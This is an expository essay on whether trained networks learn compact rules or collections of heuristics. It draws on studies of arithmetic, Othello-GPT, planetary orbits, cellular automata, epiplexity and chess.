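In 147 + 256, for example, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, so whether the answer starts with 3 or 4 depends on the units. With two numbers and random digits, a column adds up to exactly 9 one time in ten, so the heuristic of looking one column ahead determines the carry 90 percent of the time. With three numbers, the carry into a column can be 0, 1 or 2, and 20 percent of carries can't be determined this way. With four numbers, it is 30 percent. This fits Baeumel and colleagues' observation that the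 heuristic works fairly well for two numbers but fails for more.

A rule that looks only a fixed number of digits ahead fails on longer chains of carries. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes an early one-layer network for addition that failed on sums such as 77,778 + 22,222. The same work trained a network that adds six-digit numbers accurately, so networks can learn to handle these chains when the length of the numbers is fixed. They have difficulty with numbers longer than those they trained on. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested addition on numbers up to and beyond the longest in each model's training. Every model was almost perfect up to that length, but accuracy collapsed beyond it. Six remedies from earlier research shifted the point of collapse,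 some of them a long way, but none prevented it.

Barman and colleagues connect this to a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers are consistent with addition, but also with "quus", an operation that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Barman and colleagues conclude that no finite set of correct answers can show that a model has learned the rule.

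Description length offers a partial reply. In any ordinary programming language, a program for quus is a program for addition plus a test and two extra numbers, so a learner that prefers short programs will choose addition. But someone could design a language in which quus is the basic operation and addition is defined with an exception. The cliff suggests that the networks did not learn the short program for addition, even though nothing in their training data ruled it out.

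### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters. Researchers trained it to predict which moves are legal next, using random legal games written as lists of moves such as C3 and D5. Although its training data included no boards, researchers can apply a linear formula to its internal activity and determine with over 99 percent accuracy whether each square is empty, holds a disc of the player to move, or holds one of the opponent's. When they edit this internal board, the network's predictions change to match.

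In 2024, researchers studying how the network computes the board and the legal moves found many rules that each cover a small area. For example, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, one rule raises the network's estimate that B4, C4 and D4 belong to that player. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers then correct the estimate. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played so far, which is useful because nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves.

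The group listed 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, each a line of enemy discs with an empty square at one end and a friendly disc at the other. Neurons in three of the later layers detected 75 percent of these patterns almost perfectly. The group's best guess was that the network consists of many independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also contains a compact algorithm.

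*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a later post by a student, tested whether single neurons carry out readable rules for flipping discs. Each rule named a friendly disc, a direction and the number of enemy discs in between. The author matched neurons to these rules, silenced all the other neurons in a layer, and checked whether the layer still flipped the right discs. It did no better than with every neuron silenced, except in later layers, where the test had left many neurons active. The author calls this mild evidence against the idea, and adds that the test covered one narrow family of rules and that the code may have contained a mistake. The network could also spread each rule over several neurons, in which case it could still use many partial rules that a search of single neurons would miss.

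Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained a six-layer transformer on a 6 × 6 board. Instead of studying single neurons, Zhang split the activity of each layer into thousands of components, only a few of which are active at once. Simple decision trees, built from yes-or-no facts about the game, described 58.1 percent of the components in the first layer almost perfectly, but only 1.8 percent in the last. Zhang attributes much of the gap to a lack of suitable facts to build the trees from. The late layers may therefore follow rules that nobody has written down, so we can't tell from this result how regular they are.

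### One program or one circuit for each size

These partial rules are weak evidence that the networks missed the algorithm, because a loop needs one step after another and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Tracking an Othello game can take 60 updates of the board, and Othello-GPT has eight layers. It can't reuse its finished board from the previous move, because a layer can only read what earlier layers have produced. If the board after move 19 is complete at layer 6, layer 1 can't read it when the network processes move 20. So the network has to work from half-finished boards, and rules that are usually right are a sensible way to do that.

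The student's post contains some evidence of this. Attention heads in Othello-GPT copy the colour of each disc from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. Each layer represents the board accurately up to a certain point in the game, and less accurately after that. A simplified version of the copying mechanism reproduced what the attention layers did on 82 percent of occupied squares.

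Engineers face the same problem when they design fast adding circuits, and their solution also looks like a bag of rules. To avoid waiting for a carry to travel, a circuit can check every possible journey at once. There is a carry into column i if, for some earlier column j,

- the digits in column j add up to 10 or more, and
- the digits in every column between j and i add up to exactly 9.

For five columns, this makes 15 checks. One of them, "the units make at least 10 and the next four columns each make 9", produces the leading 1 in 100,000. For a hundred columns, there are 5,050 checks. Someone who examined the hundred-column circuit one part at a time would find thousands of special cases and no loop, although the two conditions above generate every case.

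This is the difference between a program and a circuit. One program can add numbers of any length, but a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so each length needs its own circuit. In principle, the circuits for different lengths could have nothing in common, and each could store a list of answers. Computer scientists call a family of circuits *uniform* if a single program can print the circuit for any length. A circuit in a uniform family has a short description, however many parts it has, because the printing program and the length are enough to specify it.

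A short program can generate all the legal-move patterns in Othello. It goes through every square, direction and number of trapped discs, and keeps the combinations that fit on the board. This gives 672 patterns along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals, for a total of 1,036, the same number the researchers listed. A 6 × 6 board has 360 patterns and a 16 × 16 board has 10,780, but the program changes by only a character or two. A network that checks every pattern with a separate neuron is therefore a bag of heuristics with a short description.

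The reply shows that we should expect a network of fixed depth to contain a bag of heuristics, but not that the bags found so far are close to the shortest possible. Othello-GPT has about 24,000 parameters for every legal-move pattern, so training put little pressure on it to be compact, and it still makes an illegal prediction about once in 10,000 moves. The arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues identified often fail to fire on problems that fit their own patterns. A full description of either network would need the program that prints the regular rules and a list of every way the network departs from them. None of these studies measured how long that list is.

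The program that prints the rules also exists only in the researcher's description. Training adjusts the rules themselves, using examples of the lengths it has seen, and the network need not contain any way to generate the rules for the next length. This would explain the sharp drop in accuracy that Barman and colleagues found. A network can have a good circuit for every length up to ten digits but nothing that would produce the circuit for eleven.

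### Writing out the working

A model that writes out its working is not limited to the depth of a single pass. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the model can run the loop over several passes. MathWorks' *nanoGPT Arithmetic Explorer*, a script for training a small transformer to add, includes a format in which the model writes the digit and the carry for every column. Trained without such help, the model sometimes stalls on carries. The script is a demonstration and does not compare the formats statistically.

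If a model writes down each carry, every step of an addition depends only on two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are 200 possible cases however long the numbers are. In Othello, a model could write out all 64 squares after every move, which would take up to 3,840 symbols per game. It would then only have to apply the flipping rule for one move at a time.

Length still matters somewhat, because the model has to find the next column in a text that may be longer than any it has seen. Barman and colleagues note that success on longer numbers depends heavily on how a model represents positions and how the numbers are laid out. In their experiments, even an explicit description of the rule was not enough for models to apply it reliably at every length. Each written step can itself be a bag of heuristics, but the bag no longer has to grow with the length of the sum or the game.

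## Planetary orbits: a natural task with a short law

The rules of Othello are short because people have to learn them. Nothing similar guarantees a short rule for the motion of the planets, but Isaac Newton published one in 1687. The Sun pulls each planet towards itself with a force that falls with the square of the distance between them. With the Sun at the origin, this gives the differential equation

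d²**r**/dt² = −GM **r**/|**r**|³

where **r** is the planet's position, M is the Sun's mass and G is a constant. The left side is the planet's acceleration. The right side is an arrow of length GM/|**r**|² that points at the Sun.

A program can follow an orbit by applying this law in small steps of time Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous − GM × current/|current|³ × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the Sun. In units where GM = 1, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 is at (0.9801, −0.1987) and, 0.2 time units later, at (1, 0). The formula gives its next position as (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987), and smaller time steps make the error smaller.

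Johannes Kepler had found a different short description decades earlier. Each orbit is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus:

r = a(1 − e²)/(1 + e cos θ)

Here r is the planet's distance from the Sun, a is half the length of the ellipse, e measures how elongated it is, and θ is the planet's angle around the Sun, measured from its closest point. Kepler's other two laws describe the timing. A line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and the square of the orbital period is proportional to a³. According to *AI Feynman* (2019), Kepler discovered that Mars's orbit is an ellipse after four years and about 40 failed attempts.

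Newton's and Kepler's laws both need five numbers to describe one planet moving in a plane. Newton's needs GM and two coordinates each for the starting position and velocity. Kepler's need the size, elongation and orientation of the ellipse, the period, and the planet's starting point. At 32 bits each, five numbers take 160 bits, plus a short program that is the same for every orbit. A plain list of 1,000 positions on a grid of 7,000 by 7,000 cells takes about 25,500 bits. Either law therefore gives a much shorter description of these data than a list does, and the two laws' descriptions are nearly the same length. Kepler's laws don't include forces and are only approximate when planets pull on each other, whereas Newton's law can cover extra bodies by adding terms of the same form.

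### Accurate predictions without a law of force

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million sequences of positions, each from a solar system with one star and up to ten planets, and left out the weak pulls between planets. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999). A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

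To find out what the network had learned, they used an *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others when several fit the data. The probe works as follows:

1. Choose the quantities that the suspected law depends on. For Newton's law, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the *state*.
2. Invent 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples, in which the answer is a simple function of the state.
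3. Train a separate copy of the network on each task, and collect its answers to new inputs.
4. Compare the answers for pairs of inputs. If the network works from the state, inputs with similar states should get similar answers in task after task, and inputs with different states should not.

This pattern was weak in the orbit network compared with a reference learner that receives the state directly. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones. Networks trained on Othello also did poorly on the same probe, and they tended to group boards by their legal moves.

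Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems. They then applied *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. The true law is m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star. Five samples of the predictions gave five other formulas:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
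|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five laws don't contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on piecemeal heuristics and behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

The second half of that conclusion is weaker than the first. All five samples were random draws from the predictions of one network, which computes a single function. If the formula changes with every draw, the most likely explanation is that no short formula fits the predictions well. The search does work, since it found the correct law in all five samples from the reference learner, which was given the true state. But this learner only looked up the two most similar examples in its memory. Symbolic regression can therefore extract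 a law from the predictions of a system that only stores examples, so a correct formula would not have shown that the network computes with it.

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team asked whether models had so far progressed from prediction to a deeper model of the world, not whether they could.

### Bins, noise and a short memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the task. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialized embedding, rather than giving the network positions as numbers. As with the numbers in modular addition, the network had to learn from examples that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501.

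The network learned the map only partly. Liu and colleagues searched the trained network's embeddings for directions along which the bins lined up in the right order, and the best direction for each coordinate had an R² of about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using these directions, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network needs the distance to compute the force, and it can't get an accurate distance from such a poor map, though Liu and colleagues allow that a better map might exist in a form their method can't detect. In smaller experiments with sine waves, more data improved the map and more bins made it worse. According to the formula they fitted to those results, keeping the map equally good with twice as many bins takes about 2.2 times as much data.

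A network given the coordinates as continuous numbers doesn't have to learn a map, but its long forecasts can go badly wrong. It builds them by treating its own predictions as input, so small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every size of training set they tried. Without noise, bins sometimes gave better forecasts when there was a lot of data, which probably explains why Vafa and colleagues, who tried both, chose bins.

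Even then, the network learned Kepler's description. What changed this was the *context length*, the number of past positions that the network can use. Liu and colleagues tested how well a linear formula could read various quantities from the network's internal activity:

| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
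| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network given a hundred past positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Two positions give it little to fit, but they are enough for the step-by-step version of Newton's law. The networks with long contexts also forecast more accurately, probably because noise affects an ellipse less when it is fitted to many points. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't favor Newton's law over Kepler's ellipses here. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time, so a network that had learned only about ellipses could have reproduced their data exactly.

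Two positions were enough partly because Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass. The positions show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly the star pulls. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest, so a network would need at least a third position to work out the pull. The short context has therefore not yet produced Newton's law on the original task. Liu (2026), in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, calls hard limits on context undesirable for tasks such as generating video, which has to stay consistent over a long time.

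In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) blame the measurement instead. Vafa and colleagues had trained the network further before examining it, which can overwrite what it has learned. Internò and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment without the further training and used a linear formula to estimate the force from the network's activity. On unfamiliar solar systems, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for the same kind of formula applied to the raw positions and 0.05 for the further-trained network.

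So the original network probably held information about force that the further training erased. That information was incomplete, since a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to about 83 percent of the variation. The best formula that Internò and colleagues extracted was 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term, so they did not recover the law cleanly. They attribute the erasure to training data in which every star had the same mass, but Vafa and colleagues say the masses varied in the data used for their five formulas.

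### A formula from thirty years of positions

A network with more physics built in had already led to the exact law. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) used NASA's record of the half-hourly positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons from 1980 to 2013. The network had one adjustable number for each of the 31 bodies and one small neural network that computed a vector for any pair of them. To predict a body's acceleration, the program added up its vectors and divided by its number, so the vectors act as forces and the numbers as masses.

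Lemos and colleagues trained the small network on 30 years of data, then applied symbolic regression to its outputs. The search tested over a hundred million formulas and scored each by the accuracy it gained relative to its added complexity, much like the trade-off in a two-part code. The highest-scoring formula was Newton's law. The masses, which were also learned from the data, were off by 9.1 percent on average. When the researchers replaced the small network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 percent.

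The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted off course after several months. The network's differences from the formula were errors, so a description of the planets can leave them out.

The success of Lemos and colleagues depended on building in Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and third law (every force has an equal and opposite reaction), and on training the network to treat all directions alike. Finding Kepler's ellipse took similar help. In *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), Khoo, Yang and colleagues gave a symbolic regression program 180 positions of Mars from Kepler's tables. When they supplied the angle as a plain number, the best result was a cubic polynomial, which cannot repeat after a full turn as an orbit does. When they supplied the angle's sine and cosine, the program found an ellipse with an eccentricity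 of 0.0925, close to the modern value of 0.0934. Some regularities can be found with less help. *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a method that found Kepler's third law from the periods and sizes of 13 orbits.

The five formulas of Vafa and colleagues reflect the heuristics of one network with one way of encoding positions, so they don't show that gravity is a collection of special cases. Researchers recovered Newton's law when they used learners whose assumptions matched it.

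The built-in assumptions are part of the description, so strictly they should count towards its length, but Newton's second and third laws add only a few lines to a program. Knowing which assumptions to choose is a harder problem. Liu and colleagues tried a context of two because they knew that Newton's law needs only two positions, and Lemos and colleagues built in two of Newton's three laws of motion. When nobody knows the law, a failed search could mean that the assumptions were wrong or that there is no short law to find.

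### Three bodies

Planetary orbits are also an unusually easy case. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, and its position data had no measurement errors. NASA's data is cleaner than raw telescope observations because NASA computes the positions from a physical model fitted to observations.

Adding a third body of similar mass leaves the law unchanged but makes the motion much harder to predict. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine Learning for Chaotic Three-Body Dynamics in Astrophysics*, simulated 160,000 triple systems close to the boundary between those that stay together and those that break up. A model predicted the outcome well from an early stretch of the motion. Given one system that would survive and one that wouldn't, it rated the survivor as more likely to survive 98.5 percent of the time. Forecasts of the exact paths were much less successful,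 and their errors built up in every model tested.

In such a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting positions grow exponentially. If an error doubles every ten orbits, forecasting ten orbits further takes one more binary digit in each starting value. The law stays the same length, but the number of digits needed grows in proportion to the length of the forecast. There is also no practical equivalent of Kepler's ellipse for calculating a distant future position directly, so a program generally has to compute the steps in between.

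## Cellular automata: short rules that are slow to run

A long forecast of three bodies needs many digits, and it also needs many steps, even when the starting state is known exactly. Cellular automata show the need for many steps separately from the need for many digits. An *elementary cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, that all update together at each step. Each cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight new values, one for each pattern. There are 2⁸ = 256 such rules, numbered 0 to 255.

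Rule 30 sets each cell to

left XOR (centre OR right)

OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. From a single 1 in a row of 0s, the first four steps are:

```
step 0   0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
step 1   0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
step 2   0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0
step 3   0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0
step 4   1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The middle cell is 0 at step 2 because it and both its neighbours were 1 at step 1, and 1 XOR (1 OR 1) = 0. Further down, much of the pattern looks random.

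A program that computes a million steps of a cellular automaton is almost as short as one that computes four, but it takes far longer to run. Looking up the answer in a table would be faster, but the table grows exponentially with the number of steps. After t steps, a cell depends on at most 2t + 1 of the starting cells, so a table for eight steps has 2¹⁷ = 131,072 entries and a table for twenty has about 2.2 trillion. A predictor can be both short and fast only if the rule has a shortcut that avoids computing every step.

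Some rules have a shortcut that gives a later row without computing the rows in between. Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left neighbour. After 48 steps, an even number, the reversals cancel out, and the row is the starting row moved 48 places to the right. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram compares automata with shortcuts to an idealized planet, whose position at any time can be calculated from a formula.

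Other systems seem to have no shortcut. Wolfram calls a system *computationally irreducible* if predicting it takes almost as many computational steps as the system itself takes. He suspects that the rules behind complex behaviour are often extremely simple, but argues that there can be no easy theory of what they produce. The claim that most complex-looking automata are irreducible is a hypothesis based on computer experiments. The definition of irreducibility is also loose, because it isn't always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer.

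### Structure and noise under a time limit

Finzi and colleagues turned the trade-off between length and speed into two quantities. Let X be a random dataset and T a limit on running time. Among all the programs P that run within the limit, let P* be the one that minimises the two-part code

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits, P(X) is the probability it assigns to the data, and E is the average over possible datasets. Then

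- epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|
- time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity is the number of bits of structure that a predictor can use in the time it has, and time-bounded entropy is the number of bits that it still can't predict. A million coin flips have about a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best model is a short program that gives every sequence the same probability. A long string of alternating 0s and 1s has very little of either.

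Suppose a predictor for rule 30 must compute one cell eight steps later from the starting row, for a very large number of rows. If it has time to run the rule, the best model is a few lines of code. If it has time for only a single lookup, it needs something like the table of 131,072 bits. At twenty steps, the table takes more bits to describe than it saves in predicting the data, unless the dataset is enormous. The best model for a single-lookup predictor may then be a coin flip, in which case the epiplexity is close to zero.

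Finzi and colleagues tested three rules on rows of 64 cells. They first ran each random starting row for 1,000 steps to get past the less interesting early patterns. Then they trained transformers of many sizes to predict the row 48 steps ahead, and estimated both quantities from the training runs.

| Rule | New value of a cell | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
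| 15 | NOT left | quickly reached the best possible | low | low |
| 30 | left XOR (centre OR right) | none | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | centre XOR (left OR right) | slow but continuing | medium | high |

The formulas for rules 30 and 54 are identical except that "left" and "centre" are swapped. Yet the networks learned nothing from one and a great deal from the other, so a rule's length is a poor guide to how much a predictor can learn from its output.

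The experiment doesn't prove that rule 30 has no fast predictor, and the theorem of Finzi and colleagues about cryptographic generators doesn't cover rule 30. The theorem is that stretching k random bits into n with such a generator increases time-bounded entropy by nearly n − k bits for any predictor limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n). Shannon entropy, the standard measure of randomness, and Kolmogorov complexity can't increase this much, because the stretching program is short and adds no randomness.

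Their theorem about structure is much weaker. It shows that, under an assumption similar to the existence of secure generators, there are datasets of n bits whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n. The base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that logarithmic growth is far slower than the growth they estimate for some natural data. The proof also doesn't identify a particular dataset. The evidence that short programs can produce large amounts of learnable structure therefore comes mainly from experiments.

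*PRECOCIAL* (2026) provides some evidence that epiplexity measures something useful. It trained language models first on the output of 26 small programs and then on ordinary text. Models whose first training data had more epiplexity tended to predict Wikipedia text better. The rank correlation between epiplexity and the models' final perplexity, a measure of error, was −0.64. The randomness left in the data had almost no correlation with final perplexity (−0.08). Epiplexity was less reliable for ranking similar programs from a single search.

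### When a catalogue gives way to a loop

In a second experiment on rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the row that comes 64 steps later. One set of models predicted it directly. The others first wrote out intermediate rows, and the researchers counted the extra time and bits against them.

With little computation, models that predicted the result directly gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Finzi and colleagues think these models were learning the moving shapes that rule 54 produces and what happens when the shapes collide. Beyond a certain budget, the models that wrote out 16 jumps of four steps suddenly became better. The total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the models had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly.

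Writing out two, four or eight jumps didn't help. One likely reason is the size of each jump. Four steps of the rule depend on nine cells, which can form 512 patterns, while eight steps depend on 17 cells, which can form 131,072 patterns.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes a related effect in simulated markets, where the epiplexity of the data can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code. But the code helps only a learner with time to run it. Finzi and colleagues expect such collapses to be uncommon. They think more computation will usually reveal more structure in natural data at realistic budgets.

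Conway's Game of Life runs on a two-dimensional grid where each cell has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A catalogue of shapes for this game might include the block and the glider. A block is a 2 × 2 square of live cells that never changes by itself, because each cell has three live neighbours. A glider is a five-cell shape that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. To predict a lone glider 400 steps ahead, a program can update the whole board 400 times or move the glider 100 cells diagonally.

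The second method is much faster, but it needs entries for the glider and for what gliders do when they hit blocks, other gliders and anything else on the board. Ten shapes make 55 kinds of pair, and each pair can meet at various positions and times. Larger boards have room for more shapes, so Finzi and colleagues expect the best catalogue for a predictor with little time to grow without limit as the board grows, while the program for a predictor with enough time stays the same length.

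They use this to define *emergence*. A system is emergent if a fast and a slow predictor need models of about the same length to predict one step, but the difference in length grows without limit as the number of steps increases. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, but they offer the rule 54 experiment as evidence that some systems do.

### The writer and the reader

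The predictors so far lacked time to run the generating program, but a predictor can also be at a disadvantage because it has to work in the opposite direction from the program. Finzi and colleagues take an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the culprit's name when it is revealed near the end of a murder mystery, a model must work out who did it from the clues. The author may never have had to solve the mystery, because they could choose the culprit first and then plant the clues.

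Writing the book is *sampling*, which means producing one outcome at random. If z stands for the hidden facts and x for the text, the author picks one z and writes an x to fit it. A reader who wants the probability of the text has to consider every z:

P(x) = Σ P(z) P(x | z), summed over all z

The sum has six terms when there are six suspects and no other secrets, but about a million when there are twenty independent yes-or-no secrets. The definition of epiplexity takes account of this difference, because it requires a program both to produce samples and to compute the probability of any given outcome within the time limit. The author's method only produces samples.

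To measure how much computation inference takes, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid between zero and five of the starting cells from the network. Hiding cells makes the data hardly any harder to generate, but it makes the result harder to predict. Hiding h cells leaves 2^h possible starting rows, and each cell of the answer given to the network can rule out some of them. The networks eventually predicted as well as possible, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h, as it would if they were checking every possible starting row. Their estimated epiplexity also grew.

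Hidden facts are sometimes much easier to infer. In a companion experiment, a table of random probabilities determined which of eight symbols followed which. The network saw part of the table and then a sequence of 512 symbols, and it learned to use the probabilities it had seen and estimate the rest by counting. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when the network saw all of it or none of it. The network learned to estimate probabilities even though the program that generated the sequences contained no method for doing so.

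The order of the data matters for a similar reason. In theory, describing an input and then its output takes as many bits as describing them in the reverse order. Finzi and colleagues prove that this equality fails under a time limit for *one-way permutations*, functions that rearrange the possible inputs and are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The difference eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. Their transformers predicted the result of eight steps of rule 30 from the starting row as well as possible, but fell short when predicting the starting row from the result. They found a similar asymmetry in chess records. Rule 30 is widely believed to be one-way, but the theorem does not prove this.

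Finzi and colleagues also conjecture that there is no fixed limit on how much longer the best predictor can be than the program that generated the data, even if the predictor has somewhat more time. If they are right, finding a short generating process for language or images would not show that a short, fast predictor exists.

### Predicting less than everything

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), asked whether a simpler rule could predict a summary of an automaton's cells, rather than every cell. To *coarse-grain* an automaton, they divided its row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single symbol. They then looked for a second rule that predicts the symbols exactly. Running the original rule for N steps and then summarising must always give the same result as summarising first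 and running the second rule for one step.

Rule 146, for example, gives 1 only for the patterns 001, 100 and 111, and its output looks random. We can summarise its cells in blocks of three, counting a block as 1 only if all its cells are 1. If three neighbouring blocks are 111, 111 and 110, the 0 at the end spreads inwards by one cell per step, so after three steps the middle block is 110 and counts as 0. The summary therefore turns 1, 1, 0 into 0. Working through the other combinations in the same way shows that a block is 1 after three steps only if it and both its neighbours were 1. This is rule 128, which is easy to predict. It describes exactly how large solid regions shrink but leaves out the smaller detail.

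In rule 184, a simple model of traffic, a 1 is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Counting the cars in each pair of cells gives a three-symbol rule that tracks traffic jams, flowing traffic and empty road. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, because people who study physical systems usually want a summary.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, but that number overstates the result because some of the summaries contain almost no information. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, yet it coarse-grains to rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0. The summary marks a block as 1 only if it contains a particular pattern that rule 110 can never produce, so it always predicts that the pattern will be absent. They concede that this is trivial.

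Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain 16 of the rules, including rule 30. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search among elementary rules to blocks of seven cells and found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for rule 30. Rule 54 coarse-grained to rules 0 and 255, which again means only that some pattern never occurs. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that almost every automaton has a simpler description at a large enough scale, but their evidence is numerical and much of it concerns missing patterns.

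Chaotic systems can also have predictable summaries. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of a fluid heated from below, and had it predict the state so far ahead that a small error would have grown about ten trillion times. Giving the model the starting state barely improved its predictions, but it still learned roughly how often the system visits each region of its butterfly-shaped path.

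### Are physical targets easier?

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, argue that physics favours targets that small networks can learn. Its equations tend to involve low powers of the variables. They are also local, meaning that each thing interacts directly with only a few others, and symmetric, meaning that the same law holds everywhere. These properties greatly reduce the number of parameters needed. For example, a formula with a separate coefficient for every pair of 1,000 variables in a row needs 499,500 of them. If only neighbours interact, it needs 999, and if every neighbouring pair interacts in the same way, it needs one.

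Poggio's compositions of functions with few inputs have *compositional sparsity* if the number of component functions is manageable. A deep network can then represent the component functions one by one, so its size need not grow exponentially with the total number of inputs.

Both arguments help explain why compact networks for natural tasks can exist. But rule 30 has all of these properties too. In arithmetic modulo 2, the new value of a cell is

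left + centre + right + centre × right

Each term in the rule's formula multiplies at most two variables. The same local rule applies to every cell, so running it for 48 steps on 64 cells means applying one three-input function 3,072 times. A network with enough layers could carry out these steps exactly. Locality, symmetry and compositional sparsity keep the network small, but they don't reduce the number of steps or guarantee that a network trained on the first and last rows will learn the steps in between.

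Physical systems are often easier to predict than rule 30 also because people rarely ask for the exact state after many steps. They ask whether a triple star system will break up, or where a traffic jam will be. When such summaries of the state follow simple rules of their own, a predictor can skip most of the computation.

Finzi and colleagues say that a simulation of the basic laws of physics might, in principle, be a much shorter description of photographs and books than any network, but that it would probably require too much computation for any physical predictor to use. For practical purposes, natural data would then contain a lot of structure that has to be learned.

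### Short learning rules and long results

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) apply a similar distinction to learning. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They suggest that the brain's rules for development and learning may also be far easier to describe than the connections those rules produce.

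Lillicrap and Kording's examples are games and everyday knowledge. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. For Go, nobody knows a compact way to judge a position, and Lillicrap and Kording describe its rules of good play as heavy-tailed, meaning that after a player has learned any small number of them, the rest still contain a lot of useful information. Everyday knowledge is even harder to compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and they know similar facts about thousands of other things.

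The Go network and the object recogniser are long for different reasons. The rules of Go are short, and a program with unlimited time could choose perfect moves by searching every line of play. The weights of a network that learned only by playing against itself can also be described briefly, by giving the rules of the game, the learning code and the random seed. Recovering the weights from that description means repeating the whole training run. For an object recogniser, the description must also include the training photographs, because the learning code doesn't determine what a balloon looks like.

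## Chess: short rules and large libraries of patterns

The rules of chess, like those of Go, fit on a page, and they determine the best move in every position. Because the rules also bring endless games to a close, a program can work backwards from the final positions. Score a position as 1 if the player to move can force a win, 0 if best play leads to a draw, and −1 if the opponent can force a win. Then, in any position where the game is not over,

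V(s) = the largest value of −V(s′), over every position s′ that a legal move can reach

where V(s) is the score of position s. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. A program that applies this formula is only a few pages long and, with unlimited time, would play perfectly. But there are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions with just eight pieces on the board, and a game starts with 32.

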